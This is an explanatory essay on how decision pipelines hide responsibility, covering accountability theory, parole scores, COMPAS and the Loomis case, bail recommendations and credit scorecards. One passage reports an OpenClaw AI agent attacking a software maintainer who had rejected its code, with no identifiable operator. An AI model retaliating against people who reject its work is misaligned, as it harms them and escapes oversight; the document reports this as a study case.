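# Do decision procedures older than AI predict where AI will erode responsibility?

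## How procedures can hide who is responsible

Large organisations usually make serious decisions about people through decision pipelines rather than by asking one official to think each case through. A decision pipeline is a fixed series of steps, shared among people and tools, that turns records about a person or place into a decision. For example, a parole board consults a score computed from a prisoner's record, a benefits office applies a table of rules to a claimant's declared income, an insurer has a reviewer check a claim against a checklist, and an air force strikes places that other staff listed earlier. Such pipelines are older than artificial intelligence, but many now include AI as decision support, meaning software that scores, ranks, flags, drafts or recommends while a person formally decides.

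Pipelines make decisions faster and more consistent, and they leave a written record. They also divide a decision into so many small contributions that the person it harms may be unable to find anyone who made it. Writers since the 1960s have given this experience several names, which describe different problems with different remedies. Some names refer to cases where nobody is responsible, while others refer to cases where somebody has hidden the responsibility or shifted it onto the wrong person.

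### Responsibility, accountability and liability

*Accountability sinks*, Working Library's reader's note on Dan Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine*, gives the example of a hotel company executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve a figure on the balance sheet. Later a guest arrives to find the room isn't ready, and the clerk can't say when it will be and can offer only a voucher. The example helps to separate three ideas that people don't usually distinguish in ordinary speech.

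Responsibility belongs to the person or body that made a decision, could have made it differently and can rightly be asked to answer for it. In the hotel, that is the executive and not the clerk, who made no decision.

Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its decisions to a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or a parliament, that can question them and impose consequences. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition for AI. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) divides the forum's role into three powers: to request information, to discuss it with the actor and to sanction the actor. The guest has none of these powers over the executive. The company's board may have all three, but it sees the company's balance sheet and not what happens at the front desk.

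Legal liability determines who must pay or bear a penalty. If the guest has a right to a refund, the company owes it, and neither the executive nor the clerk loses anything. In an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, while the captain's employer owes the money for the lost lives and property. Liability can work well where accountability is missing, so the hotel could refund every guest for years without anyone having to explain the staffing cut.

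### Accounts of the missing decision-maker

The best-known name for this condition is "rule by Nobody", from Arendt's *Reflections on Violence* (1969). Political thinkers since the Greeks had sorted governments by whether one person, a few, the best or the many ruled. Arendt added bureaucracy, which she described as an intricate system of offices in which nobody bears responsibility. She reasoned that if tyranny is government that gives no account of itself, bureaucracy is its most extreme form, because there is "no one left who could even be asked to answer". In this passage she criticizes bureaucracy in general and doesn't examine any particular office.

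Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, so it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, and argued for testing each person's responsibility separately. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) restates the tests. A person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.

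Thompson rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." It is often true in an office, where one official can replace another, but if it clears one official it clears all the others, leaving no one responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Similarly, failing to foresee a subordinate's particular mistake does not excuse an executive if mistakes of that kind were probable.

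Thompson concedes that even after every individual has received a fair share of blame, the harm that a large organisation does can still exceed the sum of the shares. He proposes also looking for those who designed the flawed process, or who had the knowledge and authority to redesign it and did not, and appointing named overseers for the future. Investigators are sometimes unwilling to look for individuals to blame. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 declined to assign individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of names "would have blown the commission apart".

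Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a rule or system absorbs complaints and no person has to answer. On his account, a sink works only if it prevents the affected person's experience from changing how the system operates. He adds what he calls a fundamental law, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they are able to change it. By that law, the hotel clerk, who cannot change the decision, cannot be accountable for it. The concept of a sink also explains why such harms repeat, which Thompson's tests do not explain because they are applied to one outcome at a time.

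Machines that learn may create a real gap in responsibility. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) started from the traditional rule that a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does, which presupposes that they control it. But a learning machine keeps changing its own rules of behaviour during use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that neither can fairly be blamed, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional concepts cannot close. One of his examples is a toy robot that injures a child while learning its way around a new home.

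Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) reply in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that Matthias's argument looks only at the moment of injury. A manufacturer who sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler can be held responsible for that earlier decision. Matthias's premise also doesn't cover a scoring formula that stays the same in use, such as a points table.

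What the three philosophers fear more is concealment, which they call agency laundering. Their example is a department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it. To escape the anger of its supporters, the chair hands the question to a committee picked for its known hostility to the subject, and afterwards says that the committee decided. Five conditions define the wrong:

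1. An agent is morally responsible for some matter.
2. The agent gives another person, process or tool a causal part in it.
3. The agent ascribes to that part some reassuring quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. The agent thereby obscures the extent of his or her own causal role.
5. As a result, the agent fails to account adequately for what happened.

The fifth condition distinguishes laundering from honest delegation. If a chair sets up a committee out of a commitment to democratic government, the chair only has to explain the decision to delegate, and can do so even after foreseeing the result.

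Rubel and colleagues find the same structure in Houston, where the school district dismissed teachers based on EVAAS, a statistical score meant to capture a teacher's effect on students' test results. The district defended the score as a reliable measure of student progress, so the reason it gave teachers for their dismissal concerned their students' progress rather than their own contribution to it. The American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find this contribution to be small. Teachers also had no practical way to check their scores, because the scores depended on one another and recalculating one meant recalculating all of them.

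Blame can also shift down to the person operating a system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage, and found that responsibility fell on a human who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone, as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, describes it, protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Placing a person in a process to supervise it can therefore hide who designed it.

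### Two signatures

The computer scientists Naumov and Tao (2025) proved in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that some of this blurring is unavoidable. Their definition of responsibility, called counterfactual responsibility, builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's statement of the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. They take "could have done otherwise" to mean that, at some point before the outcome, the person had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what everyone else did.

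Suppose an office stops a family's benefit only if a caseworker signs the proposal and a supervisor then countersigns it. Person *a* is responsible for the outcome if the path to it passed through a point from which *a* could have guaranteed a different one. Let win(a, R) be the set of points from which *a* can guarantee result R. We can find this set by working backwards from the end. A final point belongs to the set if its result is R. An earlier point where *a* moves belongs if at least one choice leads into the set, and one where somebody else moves belongs only if every choice does.

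| What happens | Result | Who could have guaranteed the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker declines to sign | Benefit continues | Nobody |
| Caseworker signs, supervisor declines | Benefit continues | Supervisor |
| Both sign | Benefit stops | Caseworker and supervisor |

In the first row, neither person is responsible. The caseworker could not have guaranteed a stop, because the supervisor might have refused, and the supervisor never had a turn. In the last row, both are responsible, because either one could have prevented the stop alone. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that it invites a "circle of blame."

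They prove that any two-party procedure without diffusion is a dictatorship, meaning that one party can secure either result from the start, whatever the other does. The office could avoid diffusion by letting the supervisor decide freely and treating the caseworker's signature as advice. With more than two parties, a procedure without diffusion must be what they call an elected dictatorship, in which every path reaches a point where one party alone can settle the matter either way. But a dictatorship can still diffuse responsibility. Under the US Constitution, as they model it, Congress counts as a dictator because it can pass any bill by overriding a veto, yet when the President vetoes a bill and Congress lets it die, both are responsible.

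*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves a companion theorem that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone has full information avoids outcomes for which nobody is responsible if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. Together, the two theorems imply a stronger result for procedures in which people act in turn. If some path never gives one person the power to settle the matter, the procedure has at least one outcome for which several people are responsible and at least one for which nobody is. The two-signature office has both kinds of outcome.

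The same paper has a counterpart to the scheming department chair: a dean who may decide a question or pass it to three colleagues who vote by secret ballot. None of the three can guarantee a result, so none is individually responsible. The dean could have settled the question either way and stays responsible for every outcome. Rubel and colleagues would also hold the dean responsible.

The diffusion theorem applies to real offices only where people act one after another and each knows what the earlier ones did, which rules out simultaneous or secret votes. A majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but it can leave no one responsible under the counterfactual test. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, imagine three people who all vote to kill a cat. No single vote could have saved it, so the test holds none of them responsible,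 though most people would blame all three. Thompson's modified test of causation, designed for the excuse that one person's vote made no difference, handles this case better.

Blame also depends on what a person knew. Someone who draws the short straw could have avoided it by taking the other one, but did not know which was which. Naumov and Tao accept that blame in such cases requires knowing the strategy that would have avoided the outcome, not merely having it. A supervisor who must tell sound files from unsound ones without seeing the underlying records is in much the same position. The basic model also leaves out fatigue and quotas, so under it a supervisor with two minutes per file counts as fully able to refuse.

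Whether diffusion is a fault depends on what the second signature is for. Mohsen and Naumov treat shared responsibility as a goal and look for procedures in which at least *k* people are responsible for every harmful outcome, a property they call peer *k*-oversight. If the harm is a wrongly stopped benefit, the two-signature office has this property for *k* = 2, because one careless or corrupt official cannot cause the harm alone. They also prove that wherever *k*-oversight can be achieved by reassigning who controls which step, *k* people are enough to provide it. Whether two officials who can each say no prevent harm or only get to blame each other depends on whether the second official actually checks, which the mathematics does not capture.

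### The case for written procedure

The older tradition in the study of bureaucracy saw procedure as the way to make power accountable. Max Weber, the German sociologist, described an ideal office with a hierarchy, defined duties, impersonal rules and written records. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, explain that these features make the organisation legible, so that a citizen or a court can trace a decision from the official who made it up to an elected politician. Officials give up much of their discretion and in exchange carry little blame for acts that comply with the rules. Responsibility is supposed to move up the hierarchy rather than disappear, and Arendt's complaint applies where nobody at the top accepts that responsibility.

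Calculation can also hide who is responsible. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that agencies turned to calculation when they were weak and faced suspicious outsiders. Outsiders can accept a figure that follows from a public rule without having to trust any particular official. Porter also saw a drawback, that calculation lets officials make decisions without seeming to.

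Josh Kroll, in Brookings' *Why AI is just automation*, extends the argument to software. A banker with discretion can lend to a promising applicant who misses the formal criteria, but in practice that flexibility often favours the well connected. Critics can check each decision against a rule, and a computer can keep a complete record of the facts, the rule and the result, whereas nobody can fully record a banker's thoughts. Kroll acknowledges that a machine only applies the rule, while a clerk may notice that it does not fit the case and refer it to a superior. In early 2021 Stanford's hospital system used a points formula to allocate scarce COVID-19 vaccine. The formula gave far more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of infection, and only five of 1,300 residents, the doctors in training, got places in the first group. When staff raised the problem, a review added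 two more. Kroll considers it a fallacy to say that the computer decided, because people chose the formula or accepted it.

Schmitz and Bryson reach a similar conclusion about AI in government. They argue that bureaucratic accountability relies on people who mind losing their rank, income or liberty. Penalties can't reliably deter software in the same way, because its operators can alter or delete whatever would make it respond to them. Responsibility must therefore stay with humans, and it can, because officials can check whether a system works without understanding how it works internally. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a gap in responsibility that is hidden by treating software as if it could be held accountable, and they attribute such gaps to decisions about design and purchasing. They call for clear lines of human accountability, staff who can verify the system's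 output, and the use of AI only where it does not damage the institution's legitimacy or long-term stability.

The second requirement matters more than their example suggests. They imagine software that marks the disputed points in two documents, which a reader can check by reading the documents. An official who has only one prisoner's file cannot check whether a 30 per cent estimate of that prisoner's chance of reoffending is accurate, because doing so requires outcomes for many prisoners.

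Nguyen and colleagues argue the opposite, that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try. They drew 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions present. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code, and the agent's human operator could not be identified. But Nguyen and colleagues attribute the problem to the whole arrangement of actors, systems and institutions, and they accept that changing it can make accountability possible again. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. It remains unclear how much would have to change. A public agency can rewrite its contract with a software supplier, but an anonymous operator cannot be reached that way.

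### Six failure patterns

These theories suggest what to look for in a pipeline, with or without AI. Most of it falls into six patterns, illustrated here with invented examples.

- *Unchecked input*: staff treat a wrong or outdated record as verified because it has passed through the procedure. An old address appears on five forms, and the fifth clerk takes the other four as confirmation.
- *Default effect*: the score or rule becomes the safe choice, and departing from it needs a justification that following it does not. A parole officer must write a page to release a prisoner with a high score and nothing to keep one in.
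- *Nominal review*: a person approves the output without the time, information or power to reject it. A doctor signs a batch of refused claims without opening the files.
- *Burden of disproof*: the affected person must prove the system wrong, and its operator need not prove it right. An agency announces a debt and asks for payslips from six years ago.
- *Missing feedback*: errors do not reach the people who could correct the procedure. A tribunal reverses the same mistake every week, and nobody tells the author of the rule.
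- *Misplaced blame*: blame falls on a junior operator, on the machine or on nobody, and not on those who designed or ordered the procedure. An inquiry disciplines the night-shift analyst and leaves the quota in place.

The default effect is the downside of Weber's bargain. An official who takes no blame for following the rule takes all the blame for an override, a decision that departs from the rule, score or recommendation. Software can add psychological pressure against overrides through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it misses, when other evidence should prompt doubt. The patterns also reinforce one another, as when nominal review lets an unchecked input through and missing feedback leaves it in place.

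### Testing the prediction

If procedures themselves hide who is responsible, a procedure's history before AI should help predict its problems with AI. We can test this one procedure at a time by recording which of the six patterns the older form showed and whether any reform fixed them, then using that record to predict what the AI version will do and comparing the prediction with what happened. A pattern may carry over unchanged, get worse or disappear, and AI may introduce a failure that the older procedure never had. Only the first outcome supports the simple claim that old procedures predict new ones.

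There are reasons to expect AI to erode responsibility more than older procedures in some ways and less in others. Kroll's points about speed, scale and complete records suggest that an old error will reach more people before anyone stops it, but that investigators will find it more easily. The comparison is also difficult because an agency that buys new software may cut staff or tighten its rules in the same year, so the software may not be the cause of a worse result.

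The choice of cases is a harder problem, because famous cases are selected for failure. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, are famous because they went badly wrong. Suppose that 1,000 agencies use scores, that human review is nominal in 900 of them, and that ten agencies have scandals, nine of them with nominal review. Someone who looked only at the scandals might blame nominal review, but the scandal rate is one in a hundred in both groups. To learn whether a pattern causes harm, one also needs cases where scores worked, offices where reviewers did overrule the machine, and experiments that assign the tool at random.

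Studying known scandals can also make responsibility look easier to trace than it is. A scandal becomes public because somebody managed to trace the decision, usually late and at some expense. When a complaint goes no further than the first person who receives it, there may be no case to study.

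## Parole and sentencing scores

Parole is the release of a prisoner before the sentence ends, under supervision and on conditions. Whoever grants it has to guess which prisoners will follow the conditions. In the 1920s American sociologists began to replace the guess with an actuarial score, a number computed from a person's recorded traits using past outcomes in similar cases. Courts later began using such scores for bail and sentencing, and the record of their use now covers almost a century.

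### From Burgess's table to the Salient Factor Score

Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, describes an early and influential table that the sociologist Ernest Burgess built in 1928. Burgess took the records of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons and sorted them by 21 items, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A parolee earned one point for each item on which people in the same category had violated parole less often than average. In Burgess's printed table of 1,000 men, 1.5 per cent of those with 16 or more points had violated parole, compared with 76 per cent of those with four or fewer.

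Most men scored in between, where the table helped less. Only 110 of the 1,000 had scores at which violation was more likely than not. Predicting success for every man would have produced 285 errors, and following the table would have produced 243, or 15 per cent fewer. That is close to the average reduction of 16 per cent that Ohlin and Duncan found when they checked 22 published tables in 1949.

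Tables also went out of date. Illinois parolees of 1939 and 1940 broke parole less often than the state's 1938 table predicted, because the table was, in Schuessler's words, "equipped with memory but not foresight". Lloyd Ohlin confirmed the drift in 8,013 later cases and devised a yearly correction. The ratio between the number of people who failed in their first year and the number who would fail within five was steady, so staff could update the table without waiting five years. Researchers found and corrected this case of missing feedback decades before anyone used machine learning in a prison.

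The US Board of Parole, now the Parole Commission, tried a score in one region in 1972 and extended it to all federal parole decisions at the end of 1973. Its researchers studied 2,483 prisoners released in 1970. They used 902 of them to choose nine items from more than sixty recorded facts, then tested the resulting Salient Factor Score on the other 1,581. Success meant two years without a return to prison for a parole violation or a new sentence of sixty days or more. Hoffman (1975), in *Federal Parole Guidelines*, reports that 91 per cent of the test group with nine to eleven points succeeded, as did 55 per cent of those in the worst category, with three points or fewer.

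The score determined the column in a table whose rows ranked offences by severity. In each cell, the Board printed the customary range of months in custody for a prisoner who behaved well. The score was a prediction, but the severity ranking and the ranges were policy, because data on reoffending cannot show how long a forger deserves to stay in prison.

Take an invented prisoner serving a sentence in 1975 for forging cheques worth $30,000.

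| Item | Prisoner's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions (none = 2, one or two = 1) | Two | 1 |
| Prior incarcerations (none = 2, one or two = 1) | One | 1 |
| First committed at 18 or older | Yes, at 22 | 1 |
| Present offence did not involve car theft | Correct | 1 |
| No earlier failure on parole | Parole revoked once | 0 |
| No history of heroin or opiate dependence | Correct | 1 |
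| Finished high school or an equivalent | No | 0 |
| Six months of verified work in the last two years | No proof | 0 |
| Plans to live with spouse or children | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5** |

Five points meant a "fair" prognosis, and forgery on this scale counted as "high" severity, so the range was 26 to 32 months. A letter from a former employer confirming six months of work would raise the score to six and the prognosis to "good", which would lower the range by six months, to 20 to 26 months.

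In 1981 the Commission replaced this version with a six-item one that left out schooling, work, living plans and car theft. Its staff had found some of the old items hard to score consistently. Beck and Hoffman (Federal Probation, 1985) describe a later test that Commission staff ran on their own system. Researchers worked out the range for 100 files without seeing the hearing panel's answer, and agreed with the panel in 86 cases. In three of the other 14, the researchers' range clearly called for a significantly different decision. The General Accounting Office, a federal auditor, had alleged serious inconsistency in 1982, but it had looked at only 30 files, which the Commission said the auditors had picked for difficulty.

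### Reasons for departures

A panel could go above or below the range if it gave specific reasons. Of 5,993 first hearings in the first half of 1975, 16.2 per cent ended in a decision outside it, 8.7 per cent below and 7.5 per cent above. Hoffman counted a decision as inside the range whenever the prisoner's sentence left the panel no choice, so panels that were free to choose went outside the range somewhat more than 16.2 per cent of the time.

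The panel gave each prisoner it refused a written statement within fifteen working days, much as lenders must now give reasons to borrowers they refuse. The statement listed the severity rating, the points for each item, the range and the grounds for any departure from it. In one of Hoffman's examples, a prisoner who had stolen several cars scored four points and faced a range of 26 to 32 months. The panel went above the range because the thefts were part of a large conspiracy and the prisoner had two recent, serious disciplinary infractions. A federal court accepted such a statement as adequate, writing that the prisoner "could hardly ask for a more objective and informative evaluation".

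The procedure favoured staying within the guideline range, because a panel that departed from it had to write about the particular case, while a panel that stayed within it could use a stock sentence saying it saw no reason to depart. Yet panels left the range in about one case in six, almost as often to be severe as to be lenient, so the extra writing did not stop them from using their judgement. The Board also reviewed the guidelines every six months, and its members could see from the recorded reasons where the table fitted badly.

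### Formulas against experts

The case for letting a formula constrain experienced officials depends partly on whether it predicts better than personal judgment. In 1934 the researcher Ferris Laune asked Illinois inmates for their hunches about 150 fellow prisoners they knew. By 1950 others could check 110 of those hunches. Schuessler reports that the hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's point system, and that neither was much more accurate than making the same prediction for every prisoner.

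In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing experts' predictions with those of statistical rules. In all but one, the rule did as well as the experts or better. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of health and behaviour in 2000. The rule was clearly more accurate in 63, the expert was in eight, and the two were close in the other 65. On average, the rule was about 10 per cent more accurate. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues put the advantage at 13 per cent in 2006. One reason for it is that people, unlike rules, do not give the same facts the same weight every time.

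These are strong results, but they compare a formula working alone with a person working alone. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) make the same comparison for bail. They estimated that if an algorithm made the decisions, jails could hold 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that courts seldom work that way. A judge sees the score and then decides, so the gain depends on how the judge uses it.

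### COMPAS and the *Loomis* case

COMPAS is a commercial tool that Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. It rates a defendant from one to ten for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012, and the scores appeared in the reports judges read before sentencing.

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed terms that included six years in prison. Loomis argued on appeal that the tool's secret formula violated his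 right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but limited the use of COMPAS.

Northpointe treated as a trade secret how COMPAS weighs its factors and turns them into a score. Loomis could see his scores and 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could dispute any answer. The justices thought this was enough. But the secrecy extended beyond the weights. The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender, and a defence expert testified that judges did not know which state's population it compared defendants with. A federal prisoner in 1975 could find a mistake in his score by adding up nine numbers. Loomis could correct a wrong input, but he could not show that correct inputs had produced a wrong score. In this respect the newer tool was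 harder to contest than the old one, because of a commercial decision rather than the mathematics.

The ruling lets judges consider a score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, when they assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and when they set the terms of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. Any report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

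- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS uses a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
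- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a judge who finds that a defendant cannot safely live in the community has in effect chosen prison. The ruling also requires a judge who considers a score to name other factors that independently support the sentence. A Wisconsin judge therefore has to justify even a sentence that agrees with the score, whereas a parole panel had to justify departing from the table. This requirement should weaken the default effect.

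In Loomis's own case, the requirement was easy to meet. The judge had cited the assessment at sentencing but said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it, which nobody can check from a single case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the assessment "little or no weight".

### What judges did with scores

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides*. Within a day of an arrest, a court officer telephones a judge with the facts, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. Until June 2011 the officer could mention the defendant's risk level, which came from a checklist of points, but the judge had no guidance on how to act on it. A new law then required the officer to report the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge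 who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Because the scoring method stayed the same, Albright could estimate the effect of adding the recommendation to the information. The data cover about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

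Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants who score 13 and 14 are much alike, but only those who score 13 get the recommendation. Before the law, defendants just below the line already fared better by 6.5 percentage points, partly because of the "moderate" label. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The increase of 6.2 points, on a base of 16 per cent, is a rise of about 40 per cent. Some judges had ignored the risk levels until the law made them compulsory. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a rise of 30 to 40 per cent in such borderline cases to the recommendation alone. The estimate is imprecise because it relies on less than three months of data from before the law.

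Albright argues that a recommendation sways judges who already knew the risk level because it makes one kind of mistake less damaging to them. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error, whereas if the judge sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether release would have been safe. A judge who follows a recommendation to release can share the blame with the legislature that made it. In New York, judges routinely said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to.

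One test supports this account. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 points even for people with minor charges and no risk factors, and judges did not need a score to see that these people were low risk. That rules out new information as the main cause, but judges may simply have been doing what the legislature had told them it wanted, which would produce the same figures.

After the rise from 31 to 46 per cent, judges still demanded money or refused release in more than half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by early 2016. Nor does every release without money bail free an additional person, since a defendant who would have paid saves money but would have been released anyway. In a brief for the American Constitution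 Society (2018), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac conclude that the reform had little or no effect on how many people Kentucky locked up.

They reach the same conclusion about Virginia, which gave judges risk scores to help them keep low-risk felons out of prison. In a 2019 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores lengthened sentences for higher-scoring defendants and shortened them for lower-scoring ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), attributes much of this to judges systematically departing from the scores in ways that suggest they had other aims. For example, youth raises a person's risk of reoffending, but many judges also see it as a reason for mercy. Such a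 departure is an error only if the sole purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime.

The study with the strongest design took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly varied whether the judge at a first bail hearing saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment. Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed about 1,900 cases and found that the score had little overall effect on the judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used the same trial and found that the score did not make judges' decisions more accurate, and that following it mechanically would generally have been less accurate than the judges were. This goes against Meehl's pattern, though the evidence comes from one county and one tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model in the judge's place. It too did worse than the judges, but it was several generations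 behind today's models.

So judges in these courts often depart from the scores, which means the scores alone don't decide the outcome. But a judge can still use a score selectively, as cover. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts and finds that, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, they invoked scores at some pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions. This resembles what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, because the judge uses the score's apparent neutrality to justify a choice the judge wanted to make. Interviews can reveal this motive but can't measure how often judges act on it.

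*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon after. Misconduct by defendants barely changed. These findings support the idea that judges use recommendations as cover, but they don't prove it, because judges who became harsher before an election would produce much the same pattern.

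The unchecked input pattern also appeared in sentencing guidelines, which needed no computer. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), whom Albright cites, studied cases where somebody had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges gave longer sentences when the error raised the recommendation and shorter ones when it lowered it.

### Overrides and the newest tools

The Board of Parole could report in 1975 how often its panels departed and why, because the panels had to write down their reasons. Modern courts have no general equivalent. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges' use of risk assessment varies widely, and noted that criminal justice lacks detailed rules on what such tools should contain and how courts should review them. Albright could see the risk level and the bail decision in Kentucky's data, but not what the officer and the judge had discussed. Researchers can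 therefore count departures there but cannot learn from the reasons for them.

In July 2025 the UK's Ministry of Justice announced a tool that predicts violence among prisoners from facts such as age and earlier violent incidents in custody. The ministry was also testing software that transcribes and summarises probation officers' meetings with offenders. A summary can save an officer hours, but unless the officer reads it carefully, a mistake in it could later enter a risk assessment as an established fact.

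The sharpest recent change required no new technology. Verite News and ProPublica reported in April 2025 that a Louisiana law had made prisoners ineligible for parole if a state scoring system called TIGER rated them a moderate or high risk. Prison staff had previously used the system to plan rehabilitation. It relies on factors such as work history, criminal record and age at first arrest, and does not count courses completed in prison. A nearly blind 70-year-old man in a wheelchair lost his chance of a hearing because he was rated a moderate risk. In 1975 a federal panel could have gone below the range for him and written down why, but a Louisiana panel cannot depart from the rating because such cases no longer reach the board.

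## Credit scores and the duty to give reasons

Lenders began using actuarial scores about thirty years after Burgess built his parole table. According to the US Federal Reserve, large retail stores and finance companies began scoring applicants in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the country's largest banks, finance companies and card issuers were scoring applicants too. In the 1970s Congress gave borrowers the right to dispute the records behind a decision and to learn the main reasons for a refusal.

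### How a scorecard produces a refusal

A credit scorecard is a table that gives an applicant points for each of several recorded facts. To build one, analysts compare past borrowers who repaid with those who didn't. They may start with hundreds of facts and keep about a dozen. They usually scale the points so that a fixed increase, say 20 points, means double the odds of repayment. The lender adds up the points and refuses anyone below a cut-off. The cut-off depends on how much loss the lender will accept, so it is a policy, like the parole board's ranges.

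Suppose a lender's cut-off score for car loans is 115. An applicant has one late payment on file, uses 80 per cent of her card limits, moved house eight months ago and opened her first account ten years ago.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in two years (none = 60, one = 35, more = 10) | 35 | 42 | 53 |
| Card limits in use (under 30% = 50, 30–70% = 30, over 70% = 10) | 10 | 22 | 35 |
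| Time at address (five years or more = 35, one to five = 20, under one = 10) | 10 | 20 | 24 |
| Oldest account (seven years or more = 45, two to seven = 30, under two = 15) | 45 | 33 | 33 |
| **Total** | **100** | **117** | **145** |

She is 15 points short, and the lender must tell her why. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates consumer lending in the US. Its official commentary on refusal notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. The first compares her with applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. She trails them by 12 points on card use, 10 on time at address and 7 on late payments. The second compares her with all applicants. She trails them by 25 points on card use, 18 on late payments and 14 on time at address. If the lender gives two reasons, card use comes first under either method, followed by time at address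 under the first method or late payments under the second.

She can't learn from either ranking what would have changed the answer. Paying her cards down to 60 per cent of their limits would add 20 points and get her the loan. Waiting until she has lived at her address for a year would add only 10, which isn't enough. If the late payment belongs to somebody else, correcting the file would add 25 points and get her the loan without any change in her behaviour.

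### Two American rights

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 addresses errors in credit files. Maneesha Mithal of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) summarised its duties for a Senate subcommittee in 2013. Credit bureaus, which compile the files, must make reasonable efforts to assure "maximum possible accuracy". A lender that refuses someone because of a file must tell the applicant, who can then get a free copy and dispute its contents. According to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the bureau must forward the dispute to the company that supplied the entry, reinvestigate, and correct or remove anything inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable. Because the bureau must remove what it can't verify, the applicant doesn't, on paper, have to prove an entry wrong.

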